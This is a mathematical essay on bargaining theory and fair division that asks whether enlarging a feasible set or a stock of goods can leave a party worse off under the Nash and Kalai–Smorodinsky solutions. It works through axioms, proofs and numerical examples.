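# Resource monotonicity in bargaining and fair division: when does everyone gain from more?

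## What is a bargaining problem, and what would it mean for everyone to gain from more?

Resource monotonicity requires that a method of sharing leave nobody worse off when there is more to share. Economists and game theorists study it in bargaining theory, which deals with what parties can reach by agreement, and in the theory of fair division, which deals with goods that several people own together. Some of the best-known methods in both fields violate the requirement, even though it sounds easy to meet.

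Two people, Alice and Bob, share a computer server with 12 units of memory and 12 units of processor time. Each of Alice's tasks uses 1 unit of memory and 2 of processor time, while each of Bob's uses 2 of memory and 1 of processor time. They divide the server to maximize the product of their task counts, which gives them 4 tasks each. Then someone offers them 12 more units of processor time for free. With the extra time, memory would be the only limit, and Alice's tasks use less of it than Bob's. The largest product would come from 6 tasks for Alice and 3 for Bob (6 × 3 = 18, compared with 4 × 4 = 16). Bob would lose a quarter of his tasks, even though 4 tasks each would still be possible, so he has a reason to refuse the offer if he has a say in it.

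### The bargaining model

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the product method and the model that most later work uses. The model represents each outcome by the utilities it gives the parties, which are numbers measuring how much each party values it. It describes a bargaining problem as a pair $(S, d)$. The feasible set $S$ contains all combinations of utilities the parties can reach by agreement, and the disagreement point $d$ is the combination they get if they fail to agree. An agreement needs everyone's consent, but any party can bring about $d$ alone by walking away.

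For the original server, each person's utility is the number of tasks they run, and fractions of a task are allowed. $S$ then consists of all pairs $(a, b)$ of non-negative numbers with $a + 2b \le 12$ (memory) and $2a + b \le 12$ (processor time). If Alice and Bob cannot agree, neither runs anything, so $d = (0, 0)$.

The theory assumes that $S$ is closed and bounded, so that a best point exists and nobody can get infinite utility. It also assumes that $S$ contains at least one point that every party strictly prefers to $d$, since otherwise there is nothing to bargain about. Two further assumptions need more explanation.

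Convexity means that if two points belong to $S$, so does every point on the straight line between them. $S$ is assumed to be convex because parties can agree on a lottery. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot settle between the park and the cinema and agree to toss a coin. Each then gets the average of their own utilities from the two outings. This works only for the kind of utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced, which are constructed so that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. These utilities have no natural unit or zero, much like temperatures. If $u$ describes someone's preferences, then $10u + 3$ describes them equally well.

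Free disposal of utility means that the parties can always do worse, down to the disagreement point. If $S$ contains a point that gives Alice 4 and Bob 4, it also contains one that gives Alice 4 and Bob 2. In practice, the parties can do this by leaving part of the server idle. The link between goods and utilities depends on this assumption or a similar one.

A *solution* is a function $F$ that picks one point $F(S, d)$ from each bargaining problem. Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to interpret it. A solution can be a prediction of the outcome the parties will reach, which is tested against real negotiations. Nash took this view, as he meant his solution to determine how much satisfaction each rational bargainer should expect. A solution can also be a recommendation of what a good arbitrator would propose, which is tested by whether the proposals are reasonable. The same axiom can be plausible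 under one interpretation and doubtful under the other. For example, "bargainers never lose when their opportunities grow" might be false of real bargainers but still be a principle an arbitrator ought to respect.

On either reading, the model uses only utilities. Two negotiations with the same $S$ and the same $d$ get the same solution, even if one is about tariffs and the other about processor time. Critics have objected to this, and it matters here because "more to share" most naturally refers to things, not utilities.

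### Four solutions on one triangle

Write $x_i$ for the utility of party $i$ at a point $x$. The *Nash solution* is the feasible point that maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement:

$$N(S,d) = \arg\max_{x \in S,\; x \ge d}\; \prod_i (x_i - d_i).$$

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* needs one more ingredient, the *ideal point* $a(S,d)$. This lists the highest utility each party could get separately without pushing anyone below disagreement. The parties can almost never reach the ideal point together, so the solution goes as far towards it as $S$ allows, along the straight line from $d$:

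$$K(S,d) = d + t^*\,(a(S,d) - d), \quad t^* = \text{the largest } t \text{ for which the point lies in } S.$$

Everyone thereby gets the same fraction of their highest possible gain. The *egalitarian solution* also moves along a straight line from $d$, but gives all parties the same absolute gain, which presupposes a common scale for measuring their utilities:

$$E(S,d) = d + s^*\,(1, \dots, 1), \quad s^* = \text{the largest } s \text{ for which the point lies in } S.$$

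Finally, the *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum $\sum_i x_i$ over $S$. It ignores $d$, so it can give a party less than its disagreement payoff unless we restrict the choice to points with $x \ge d$. Many points sometimes tie for the maximum.

Kıbrıs applies solutions like these to a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The candidate prefers a high tariff and the Union prefers a low one. In one version, the Union's utility is $2(1-t)$, the candidate's is $t$, and both get 0 if the talks fail. With the Union's utility as the first coordinate, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Its outer edge lies on the line $x_1/2 + x_2 = 1$.

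| Solution | Calculation | Utilities (Union, candidate) | Tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise $x_1(1 - x_1/2)$, so $x_1 = 1$ | $(1, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | halfway from $(0,0)$ to the ideal point $(2,1)$ | $(1, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Egalitarian | $s/2 + s = 1$, so $s = \tfrac23$ | $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| Utilitarian | maximise $x_1 + 1 - x_1/2$, so $x_1 = 2$ | $(2, 0)$ | $0$ |

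Once processor time is plentiful, only the constraint $a + 2b \le 12$ matters for the enlarged server. It gives a triangle with corners at 12 and 6, which is the tariff triangle scaled up by a factor of six. Alice's 6 tasks and Bob's 3 are the Nash point $(1, \tfrac12)$ multiplied by six.

The first two rows of the table agree because the bargaining problem is a triangle, with corners at the disagreement point and at each party's best point. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* observes that such triangles are the simplest kind of bargaining problem. On them, both solutions give each party half of its maximum. The solutions can differ only if the edge bends. Suppose the Union's utility is $1-t$ and the candidate's is $\sqrt{t}$, so that the candidate is averse to risk and would rather have a moderate tariff for certain than gamble between a high one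 and a low one. The Nash solution now gives utilities of about $(0.67, 0.58)$, at a tariff of one third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about $(0.62, 0.62)$, at a tariff of about 0.38, and the egalitarian solution coincides with it because both parties have a maximum of 1. The sum of utilities is largest at a tariff of one quarter, with utilities $(0.75, 0.5)$.

### Nash's axioms

The four solutions can give up to four different answers, so we need a way to choose between them. Nash's approach was to list properties that any solution should have and see which solutions satisfy them. The modern version of his list has four properties.

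*Efficiency* means that no alternative in $S$ makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Nash assumed a slightly weaker condition, called weak efficiency, which rules out only points from which both parties could improve at once.

*Symmetry*: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.

*Scale invariance* means that changing the unit or zero of one party's utility does not change the agreement. Nash does not list it among his numbered assumptions because he built it into his account of utility. If the unit and zero of a person's utility are arbitrary, changing them changes nothing real about the bargaining problem, so it should not change the agreement.

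*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if the solution of a set $T$ lies in a smaller set $S \subseteq T$ with the same disagreement point, then it is also the solution of $S$. Nash argued that if two rational people would agree on a certain bargain when all of $T$ is available, they should be willing to agree in advance not to consider bargains outside $S$, as long as $S$ contains that bargain.

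Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies all four, the one that maximises the product of gains. To prove this, we rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is at $(0,0)$ and the product-maximising point is at $(1,1)$. Because $S$ is convex, all of it then lies on or below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, so we can enclose it in a symmetric region with its edge on that line. Efficiency and symmetry require the solution for the larger region to be $(1,1)$, and independence then requires the same solution for $S$.

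An example from Nash shows why utility gains can't be compared between people. Bill and Jack each own a few objects and can barter but have no money. The product of their utility gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean that Bill did better, because if all of Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, he would gain 50 from the same trade, and that trade would still maximise the product.

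Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. In his survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson (2022) prefers the name "contraction independence", because the usual name presupposes that the deleted alternatives were irrelevant. He also reports that Nash had misgivings about the axiom by 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected to it in 1957 because a contraction can be lopsided. If most of the deleted alternatives favoured Bob, it seems odd that losing them does not weaken his position.

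Scale invariance involves a deeper disagreement about what the utilities are. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are numbers without concrete meaning, while under the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions they measure something real, such as willingness to pay. In the tariff example, when the Union's utility is $1-t$ and the candidate's is $t$, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Doubling the Union's utility gives the triangle in the table. If this is only a change of units, the tariff should stay the same, and the egalitarian solution wrongly raises it to two thirds. If the Union's stake in the deal really has doubled, the egalitarian solution spreads the improvement over both parties. A scale-invariant solution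 cannot do this, because it must give the same tariff in both cases, which leaves the candidate at exactly $\tfrac12$.

### What happens when the feasible set grows

Monotonicity axioms require that parties do not lose when the feasible set expands from $S$ to $T$, whereas independence compares a set with a smaller one. Monotonicity axioms vary in strength depending on which expansions they cover, but in all of them $S \subseteq T$ and the disagreement point $d$ stays the same.

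*Strong monotonicity* covers every enlargement. Whenever $S \subseteq T$,

$$F_i(S,d) \le F_i(T,d) \quad \text{for every party } i.$$

*Individual monotonicity*, in the two-party case, covers only enlargements that leave one party's highest possible utility where it was, and then protects only the other party:

$$\text{if } S \subseteq T \text{ and } a_j(S,d) = a_j(T,d), \text{ then } F_i(S,d) \le F_i(T,d) \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

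The idea behind individual monotonicity is that new opportunities should not make $i$ worse off if they don't raise the most $j$ could hope for. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed four axioms that lead to a different solution from Nash's. In Kıbrıs's presentation, individual monotonicity replaces Nash's independence axiom and the other three stay the same.

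*Restricted monotonicity*, which Kıbrıs credits to work by Roth in 1979, covers only enlargements that leave the whole ideal point unchanged:

$$\text{if } S \subseteq T \text{ and } a(S,d) = a(T,d), \text{ then } F_i(S,d) \le F_i(T,d) \text{ for every } i.$$

Each axiom implies the next. If no one ever loses under a solution when the feasible set expands, then $i$ does not lose when $j$'s maximum stays the same. If both maxima stay the same, applying individual monotonicity to each party gives restricted monotonicity. The Nash solution fails even restricted monotonicity, the weakest of these axioms.

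In the server example, only strong monotonicity guarantees that Bob does not lose from the gift of processor time. Before the gift, either person could run at most 6 tasks alone, so the ideal point was $(6, 6)$. Afterwards Alice could run 12, but Bob could still run only 6 because memory limits him. Restricted monotonicity does not apply because the ideal point has moved. Individual monotonicity does apply because Bob's maximum has not changed, but it protects only Alice.

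These axioms require only that nobody loses, and "everyone gains from more" is convenient shorthand for that. In this instance, a solution that left Alice and Bob at 4 tasks each after the gift would satisfy all of the axioms.

### More goods and larger sets

Resource monotonicity instead concerns the stock of goods. Fair division studies *rules*, each of which picks a division of actual goods, given the stock and everyone's preferences. In *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson (2007) defines a rule as resource monotonic if, whenever a list of available quantities $\Omega'$ has at least as much of every good as another list $\Omega$, each party finds the bundle it gets from $\Omega'$ at least as good as the bundle it gets from $\Omega$. Thomson traces the axiom to his own work of 1978 and to papers by Roemer and by Chun and Thomson in the 1980s. *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (Moulin and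 Thomson, 1988) states it as the requirement that an increase in the aggregate endowment should benefit all agents. The definition uses only each party's ranking of bundles, not utilities.

More goods do, however, produce a feasible set that contains the old one. Suppose the old stock allowed a division that gave the parties utilities $x$. If they can throw goods away, they can hand out the same bundles from the larger stock and discard the surplus, so $x$ is still feasible. If they cannot, somebody has to take the surplus. As long as nobody minds having more, the result is at least as good as $x$ for everyone, and free disposal of utility then makes $x$ itself feasible.

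A strongly monotonic solution therefore yields a resource-monotonic rule. Once each party's utility function is fixed, the stock determines the feasible set $S$, and if the solution is applied to $S$, nobody can lose when the stock grows. This requires the disagreement point $d$ to stay fixed, which is natural if disagreement means that nobody gets anything. If disagreement means that each party takes half of the stock, then adding goods changes both $d$ and $S$, and the axioms above do not cover the case.

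A feasible set can also grow when the stock does not. Technology can improve, which Thomson treats as a separate kind of change with its own axiom. The parties may discover a new form of contract. The set can even grow because someone's attitudes change. In the tariff negotiation, the Union's utility is $1-t$ and the candidate's is $t$. If the candidate's utility becomes $\sqrt{t}$, which is at least as large as $t$ between 0 and 1, the new feasible set contains the old one and the ideal point is still $(1,1)$, but no new tariff has become available. The Nash solution moves from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to about $(0.67, 0.58)$, so both utilities rise. However, the tariff falls from one half to one third, so the candidate is worse off when judged by the tariff it obtains.

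Strong monotonicity is a stronger requirement than resource monotonicity. It requires that no one lose under any enlargement of the set of feasible utilities, while resource monotonicity requires this only for enlargements that additional goods can produce, given the goods and preferences at hand. A solution that fails strong monotonicity in general may therefore still satisfy resource monotonicity in some class of division problems.

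### Why anyone would want such an axiom

One reason is fairness among joint owners. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, argue that if all parties own the goods equally, their welfare should move in step with what they own, so more goods should not make any of them worse off. Thomson derives the axiom from a broader principle of solidarity, which requires that when circumstances change and none of the parties is responsible, either everyone ends up at least as well off as before or everyone ends up at most as well off. Solidarity alone does not determine which, but efficiency does when more goods arrive. If everyone ended up no better off and somebody ended up strictly worse off, the parties could return to the old division, which is still available and would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. An efficient rule excludes that outcome,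 so solidarity and efficiency together imply that nobody loses.

This argument is weaker if Alice built the extra processors herself, because she is then responsible for the change, the goods are arguably not joint property, and Bob's claim to protection is much less clear. Kıbrıs makes the general point that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. The case for resource monotonicity seems strongest for windfalls, inheritances, and common property whose size nobody in the group controls.

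The other reason is about incentives and does not depend on who deserves what. Bogomolnaia and Moulin point out that when a rule violates resource monotonicity, someone may gain by sabotaging the discovery of additional goods or by destroying existing ones. Bob is in this position if he can turn down the offer of processor time on behalf of both, or not tell Alice about it.

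## How can a larger feasible set hurt someone under the Nash solution?

In the server example, the gift of processor time doubled the number of tasks Alice could run on her own, so her gain at Bob's expense is perhaps unsurprising. But a party can lose under the Nash solution even when enlarging the feasible set leaves everyone's highest possible utility unchanged.

### The 1975 example

The standard example comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky. Put the disagreement point at $(0,0)$ and compare two feasible sets:

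- $S$ has corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.75, 0.75)$ and $(1,0)$.
- $T$ has corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1, 0.7)$ and $(1,0)$.

Deng (2014), in *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods*, credits them with this example and restates it with every utility multiplied by 100. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* credits them with the underlying observation that party 2 can lose even when the most it can get has gone up for each utility party 1 might receive.

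Since $T$ is convex, it contains $S$ if it contains the four corners of $S$. Three of these are also corners of $T$. The fourth, $(0.75, 0.75)$, lies just below the top edge of $T$, the line $y = 1 - 0.3x$, which has height 0.775 at $x = 0.75$.

The frontier of $S$ follows $y = 1 - x/3$ up to $(0.75, 0.75)$ and then $y = 3 - 3x$. The product $xy$ rises along the first edge and falls along the second, so the Nash solution is the corner $(0.75, 0.75)$, with a product of 0.5625. On the top edge of $T$, the product is $x(1 - 0.3x)$, which rises until the edge ends at $x = 1$. The Nash solution of $T$ is therefore $(1, 0.7)$, with a product of 0.7.

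So party 1 goes from 0.75 to 1, and party 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Each party could get at most 1 both before and after the enlargement, so the ideal point has not moved. This proves that the Nash solution violates restricted monotonicity, and so also the two stronger axioms.

Party 2 did not have to lose, because the old agreement is still available, and so are agreements that both parties prefer to it, such as $(0.76, 0.77)$. In Deng's account, Kalai and Smorodinsky complained that both parties have a good reason to demand more in $T$ than in $S$, because each could get more while the other got the same as before.

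Deng also includes an intermediate set, which helps show where party 2's loss comes from. This set extends the first edge of $S$ in a straight line beyond $(0.75, 0.75)$ to $(1, 0.667)$. Party 2's opportunities are unchanged wherever party 1's utility is at most 0.75, and all the new agreements give party 1 more than that. The Nash solution moves to $(1, 0.667)$, and party 2 loses a ninth of its utility. Moving from this set to $T$ raises the edge slightly, and party 2 recovers some of the loss.

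This can happen even when the agreement is not at party 1's maximum. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, draw two sets with curved frontiers for which the Nash solution moves from $(0.7, 0.7)$ to $(0.8, 0.65)$.

### What Luce and Raiffa had objected to

*Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* illustrates Luce and Raiffa's 1957 objection to lopsided contractions with two feasible sets that both have the Nash solution $(5, 50)$. The first could be a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(10,0)$ and $(0,100)$, and the second is the same set without the points that give party 2 more than 50. The cut lowers the most party 2 can hope for from 100 to 50, which is what the Nash solution gives it in both sets. Party 1 can object that party 2 should get less in the smaller set because its prospects have halved. Party 2 can object that it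 should get more in the larger set than in the smaller one.

This complaint is weaker than the one from 1975, because Kalai and Smorodinsky's example shows an actual loss. Here, if we reverse the example so that the smaller set grows into the triangle, party 2 fails to gain from an enlargement that seems to favour it, but nobody loses. That outcome violates no monotonicity axiom.

Both complaints concern independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) uses a version of this axiom for expanding sets, which requires that if the set grows and the solution still chooses something from the original set, it must choose what it chose originally. If a solution picks a single point, the agreement therefore either stays the same when the feasible set grows or moves to a point that was not available before. New alternatives can affect the outcome only if one of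 them becomes the agreement, not by strengthening anyone's bargaining position. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) makes the current form of the objection, arguing that the axiom keeps a solution from reflecting shifts in bargaining power when the set changes.

The axiom has had surprisingly few defenders, given how widely economists use the Nash solution. Kapeller and Steinerberger cite Peters and Wakker for the view that no powerful argument supports it, and they quote Thomson's remark that the profession probably adopted the solution because it is easy to calculate. But Thomson also observes, in a passage quoted in the blog post *independence and implementation* (2011), that anyone evaluating a bargaining situation has to simplify it, and probably should. This is a reason to ignore some features of the feasible set, but not obviously the ones the axiom ignores.

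### Why the agreement moves

Let the frontier be $y = g(x, t)$, where $x$ is party 1's utility, $y$ is the most party 2 can then get, and $t$ is a number that increases as the feasible set grows. Disagreement gives both parties 0. Subscripts denote derivatives. The slope of the frontier, $g_x$, is negative, and $|g_x|$ is the amount of utility party 2 gives up for each extra unit that party 1 receives. The derivative $g_t$ is the rate at which the frontier rises at a fixed $x$.

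The Nash solution maximises $x\,g(x,t)$. On a smooth frontier, this requires

$$g + x\,g_x = 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad |g_x| = \frac{y}{x}.$$

At the agreement, raising party 1's gain by 1% lowers party 2's gain by about 1%. If it lowered party 2's gain by less, shifting the agreement further in party 1's favour would increase the product of their gains.

When $t$ increases, the condition has to keep holding, so we can differentiate it to find how the agreement moves:

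$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{g_t + x\,g_{xt}}{2|g_x| + x|g_{xx}|}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = g_t - |g_x|\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

The second equation contains two effects on party 2. It gains $g_t$ because the frontier is higher at the old value of $x$, and it loses $|g_x|$ for each unit by which the agreement shifts towards party 1. Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging, party 2 loses overall when

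$$x\,g_{xt} > \left(1 + \frac{x\,|g_{xx}|}{|g_x|}\right) g_t.$$

The term $g_{xt}$ measures how quickly the frontier flattens as it rises. On a flatter frontier, party 2 gives up less utility for each unit party 1 gains. If the frontier rises by the same amount everywhere, $g_{xt}$ is zero and both parties gain. Party 2 loses if the enlargement raises the frontier only a little near the old agreement but flattens it a lot. A large curvature term $|g_{xx}|$ protects party 2, because the frontier soon steepens again as party 1's utility rises, so the agreement cannot move far. An enlargement that steepens the frontier can hurt party 1 in the same way.

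In a simple example, the feasible set has corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.5, 1)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1,0)$. Its sloping edge is $y = 1.5 - x$, and the Nash solution is the middle of that edge, $(0.75, 0.75)$. The set grows if this edge pivots upwards around its left end, $(0.5, 1)$, so that its slope changes from $-1$ to $-0.8$. Party 2 could now have 0.8 at $x = 0.75$. But each extra unit of utility for party 1 now reduces party 2's by 0.8 instead of 1, and the Nash solution moves to $(0.875, 0.7)$, which leaves party 2 worse off. In the notation above, $g = 1 - (1-t)(x - 0.5)$, with $t$ going from 0 to 0.2. At the start $g_t = 0.25$, $g_{xt} = 1$ and $g_{xx} = 0$, so the condition for a loss holds, since $0.75 > 0.25$.

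We can also see this without calculus, even when the solution is at a corner. The straight line through the Nash solution with slope $-y/x$ touches the feasible set without cutting into it and meets the vertical axis at a height of $2y$, so party 2 always gets half that height. In the 1975 example, the line for $S$ is $x + y = 1.5$, which meets the axis at 1.5. The line for $T$ is flatter and meets it at 1.4, so party 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though the feasible set has grown.

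When both feasible sets are triangles, the Nash solution gives each party half of its maximum. Neither maximum can fall when one triangle grows into another, so nobody loses. A loss can occur only if at least one of the two frontiers bends.

### How much a party can lose

When the feasible set grows from $S$ to $T$, every agreement in $S$ is still available, so the largest product of gains cannot fall. If every party's gain fell, the product would fall too. Under the Nash solution, the larger set therefore never makes everyone worse off.

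A limit on each party's individual loss follows from a slightly stronger fact. Suppose there are $n$ parties, disagreement gives each of them 0, and the Nash solution of $T$ gives them $N_1, \dots, N_n$. Then every feasible point $x$ at which nobody gets less than 0 satisfies

$$\frac{x_1}{N_1} + \dots + \frac{x_n}{N_n} \le n.$$

Because the feasible set is convex, we can move a small distance from the Nash solution towards $x$. The logarithm of the product then changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - N_i)/N_i$. This rate cannot be positive, because the Nash solution maximizes the product, and rearranging gives the inequality.

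At the point where party $i$ gets its highest possible utility $a_i$, the other terms in the inequality are not negative, so $a_i / N_i \le n$. Therefore $N_i \ge a_i/n$, and each party gets at least $1/n$ of its highest possible gain. Sobel proved this for two parties in 1981, and *Bridging the Gap* calls it midpoint domination. It guarantees each party at least what it would get if a coin toss decided who could dictate the outcome. Moulin showed in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies both this guarantee and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

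Party $i$'s highest possible gain in $T$ is at least as large as what it received in $S$, so it can lose at most a fraction $1 - 1/n$ of its old gain. This bound is half for two parties and 90% for ten, so the guarantee is weak in a large group.

The two-party bound is nearly tight. Let the feasible set be a rectangle with opposite corners at $(0,0)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. Both parties can have their maximum at once, so the Nash solution gives them $(0.1, 1)$. Now let the set grow just enough to include $(1, 0)$. Its new edge runs from $(0.1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ along $y = (1-x)/0.9$, and the product is largest at $x = 0.5$. The agreement moves to $(0.5, 0.556)$, so party 2 loses 44% of its utility. With 0.01 in place of 0.1, party 2 would get about 0.505, a loss of nearly half. The same construction with $n$ parties comes as close as we like to a loss of $1 - 1/n$.

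Losses this large require someone else to gain a great deal. The old agreement is still feasible in $T$, so by the inequality, the ratios of old gain to new gain, summed over the parties, cannot exceed $n$. With two parties, if party 2 keeps a fraction $k$ of its gain, party 1's gain must grow by a factor of at least $k/(2k-1)$. In the rectangle example, party 2 keeps five ninths of its gain and party 1's gain grows fivefold, the smallest increase consistent with the inequality. Bob kept three quarters of his tasks, so Alice needed at least one and a half times as many as before, which is exactly what she got.

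### The case for the Nash solution

One can accept all of this and still think the Nash solution is right, because the enlargement changes the terms on which the parties can trade utility. In $S$, starting from $(0.75, 0.75)$, party 2 loses three units of utility for every unit party 1 gains. In $T$, party 1 can go from 0.75 to 1 while party 2 goes from 0.775 to 0.7. A solution that responds to the terms of trade will give party 1 more, since that is the most productive use of the new opportunities.

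An argument of Harsanyi's, which *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* describes and traces back to Zeuthen, gives this some support as a prediction. Each party makes a proposal and works out what fraction of its own payoff it would lose by accepting the other's. We should expect the party that would lose the smaller fraction to give way. In $T$, suppose party 1 proposes $(1, 0.7)$ and party 2 proposes $(0.75, 0.775)$. Party 1 would lose 25% by giving way and party 2 would lose just under 10%, so party 2 gives way. This comparison always favours the proposal with the larger product of payoffs.

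*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) observes that the Nash solution tends to react more strongly than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to one party's bargaining advantage. This is compatible with the complaint that independence stops the Nash solution from reflecting bargaining power, because the two remarks are about different parts of the frontier. The Nash solution is very sensitive to the terms of trade close to the agreement but unaffected by changes far away from it. Whether that is a defect depends on which part of the frontier we think determines bargaining power.

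An arbitrator needs a different defence, because showing that party 2 would give way does not show that it should. Rachmilevitch (2019) offers one in *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*. He considers someone who values both a higher sum of utilities and a higher utility for the worst-off party. Such a person can accept that an enlargement sometimes lowers one of these, but only if it raises the other. Rachmilevitch proves that the two-party Nash solution always meets this requirement.

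Under the Nash solution, let $m$ be the smaller payoff and $s$ the sum of the payoffs, so their product is $m(s - m)$. Since $m$ is at most half of $s$, the product falls whenever one of $m$ and $s$ falls and the other does not rise. But the product cannot fall when the feasible set grows, so if either the smaller payoff or the sum falls, the other must rise.

| Enlargement | Agreement before and after | Smaller payoff | Sum |
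|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 example | $(0.75, 0.75) \to (1, 0.7)$ | $0.75 \to 0.7$ | $1.5 \to 1.7$ |
| Swinging edge | $(0.75, 0.75) \to (0.875, 0.7)$ | $0.75 \to 0.7$ | $1.5 \to 1.575$ |
| Rectangle | $(0.1, 1) \to (0.5, 0.556)$ | $0.1 \to 0.5$ | $1.1 \to 1.056$ |

In the first two rows, the worse-off party loses and the sum rises. In the rectangle example, party 1, who had much less, gains, but party 2 loses so much that the sum falls.

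Rachmilevitch defends the Nash solution by adding and comparing utilities, which may look odd because under scale invariance their units are arbitrary. He replies that scale invariance can be taken to rule out such comparisons only in practice, not in principle. Scale invariance also makes his result more useful. Because the Nash solution picks the same agreement whatever the units, the guarantee holds on every choice of scales, including the correct one, if one exists but is unknown. If we multiply party 2's utilities in the 1975 example by ten, enlarging the feasible set moves the agreement from $(0.75, 7.5)$ to $(1, 7)$. The sum falls from 8.25 to 8, but the worse-off party gains.

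Rachmilevitch shows that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant two-party solution with this property, among those that give both parties their maximum whenever they can have it together. I think this is a better argument for the Nash solution than independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the property is about what happens to the parties. But it only rules out enlargements that are bad on both counts, and it doesn't compensate party 2 for its loss.

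## Does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prevent such losses?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prevents the loss in the 1975 example, but not every loss. Both feasible sets in that example have the ideal point $(1,1)$, so the solution is the highest point of each set on the diagonal $x = y$. In $S$ this is the corner $(0.75, 0.75)$. In $T$ the diagonal meets the edge $y = 1 - 0.3x$ at $x = 1/1.3$, so each party's utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.769.

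The solution is older than the 1975 paper. Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), credits Raiffa with proposing it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle two-party games, and notes that Crott proposed it again in 1971 on the basis of experiments. Kalai and Smorodinsky contributed the axioms and proved that no other solution satisfies them.

### The theorem for two parties

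For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity.

We first check that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and efficiency. The first two follow directly from the definition. For efficiency, suppose we could raise party 1's payoff without lowering party 2's. If party 2 is below its maximum, mixing this improved point with a small chance of party 2's best point would make both parties better off than at the solution, so the solution would not be the highest feasible point on its line. If party 2 is at its maximum, so is party 1, and no improvement is possible.

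To show that the solution satisfies individual monotonicity, suppose the feasible set grows and party 2's maximum stays the same. Party 1's maximum stays the same or rises, so the ratio of party 1's gain to party 2's gain cannot fall. If party 1's gain fell, party 2's would have to fall too. But the old agreement is still feasible and would then be better for both, which contradicts the solution's efficiency. Party 1's gain therefore cannot fall.

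To prove that there is no other such solution, let $F$ be any solution that satisfies the four axioms, and let $S$ be any feasible set.

1. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is $(0,0)$ and the ideal point is $(1,1)$. Scale invariance lets us do this without changing the agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is now a point $(k,k)$ on the diagonal.
2. Let $R$ be the set with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(k,k)$. All four corners belong to $S$, and $S$ is convex, so $S$ contains $R$.
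3. Swapping the parties leaves $R$ unchanged, and $(k,k)$ is the only efficient point of $R$ with equal payoffs. By symmetry and efficiency, $F$ picks $(k,k)$ from $R$.
4. $R$ and $S$ have the same ideal point, so individual monotonicity applies to both parties when $R$ grows into $S$. Each therefore gets at least $k$ from $S$. Since $(k,k)$ is efficient in $S$, $F$ must pick exactly that point.

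The smaller set in the 1975 example already has the shape of $R$, with $k = 0.75$. If we apply the proof to the larger set, $R$ has its outer corner at $(0.769, 0.769)$, and any solution that satisfies the axioms must give party 2 at least 0.769.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky proof starts with a smaller set and uses monotonicity to extend its agreement to the original set, whereas Nash's proof starts with a larger symmetric set and uses independence of irrelevant alternatives to reach the original.

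The proof needs only restricted monotonicity, because step 4 compares two sets with the same ideal point. Roth remarks that this is clear from Kalai and Smorodinsky's treatment. So for two parties, any solution that satisfies restricted monotonicity and the other three axioms also satisfies individual monotonicity.

### Who can still lose

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not guarantee that everyone gains from an expansion. As Kıbrıs points out, it violates strong monotonicity because it responds to changes in the ideal point. The terminology can give the opposite impression, because individual monotonicity is often called just "monotonicity", as in the blog post *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015).

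In the rectangle example, both parties initially get their maximum, $(0.1, 1)$. The enlargement moves the ideal point to $(1,1)$, and the diagonal meets the new edge $y = (1-x)/0.9$ at $x = 1/1.9$. Party 2 falls from 1 to about 0.526, a larger loss than under the Nash solution. Individual monotonicity applies to this enlargement, but it guarantees only that party 1, who gains anyway, does not lose.

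| Enlargement | Ideal point | Party 2 under Nash | Party 2 under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 example | stays at $(1,1)$ | $0.75 \to 0.7$ | $0.75 \to 0.769$ |
| Pivoting edge | stays at $(1,1)$ | $0.75 \to 0.7$ | $0.75 \to 0.778$ |
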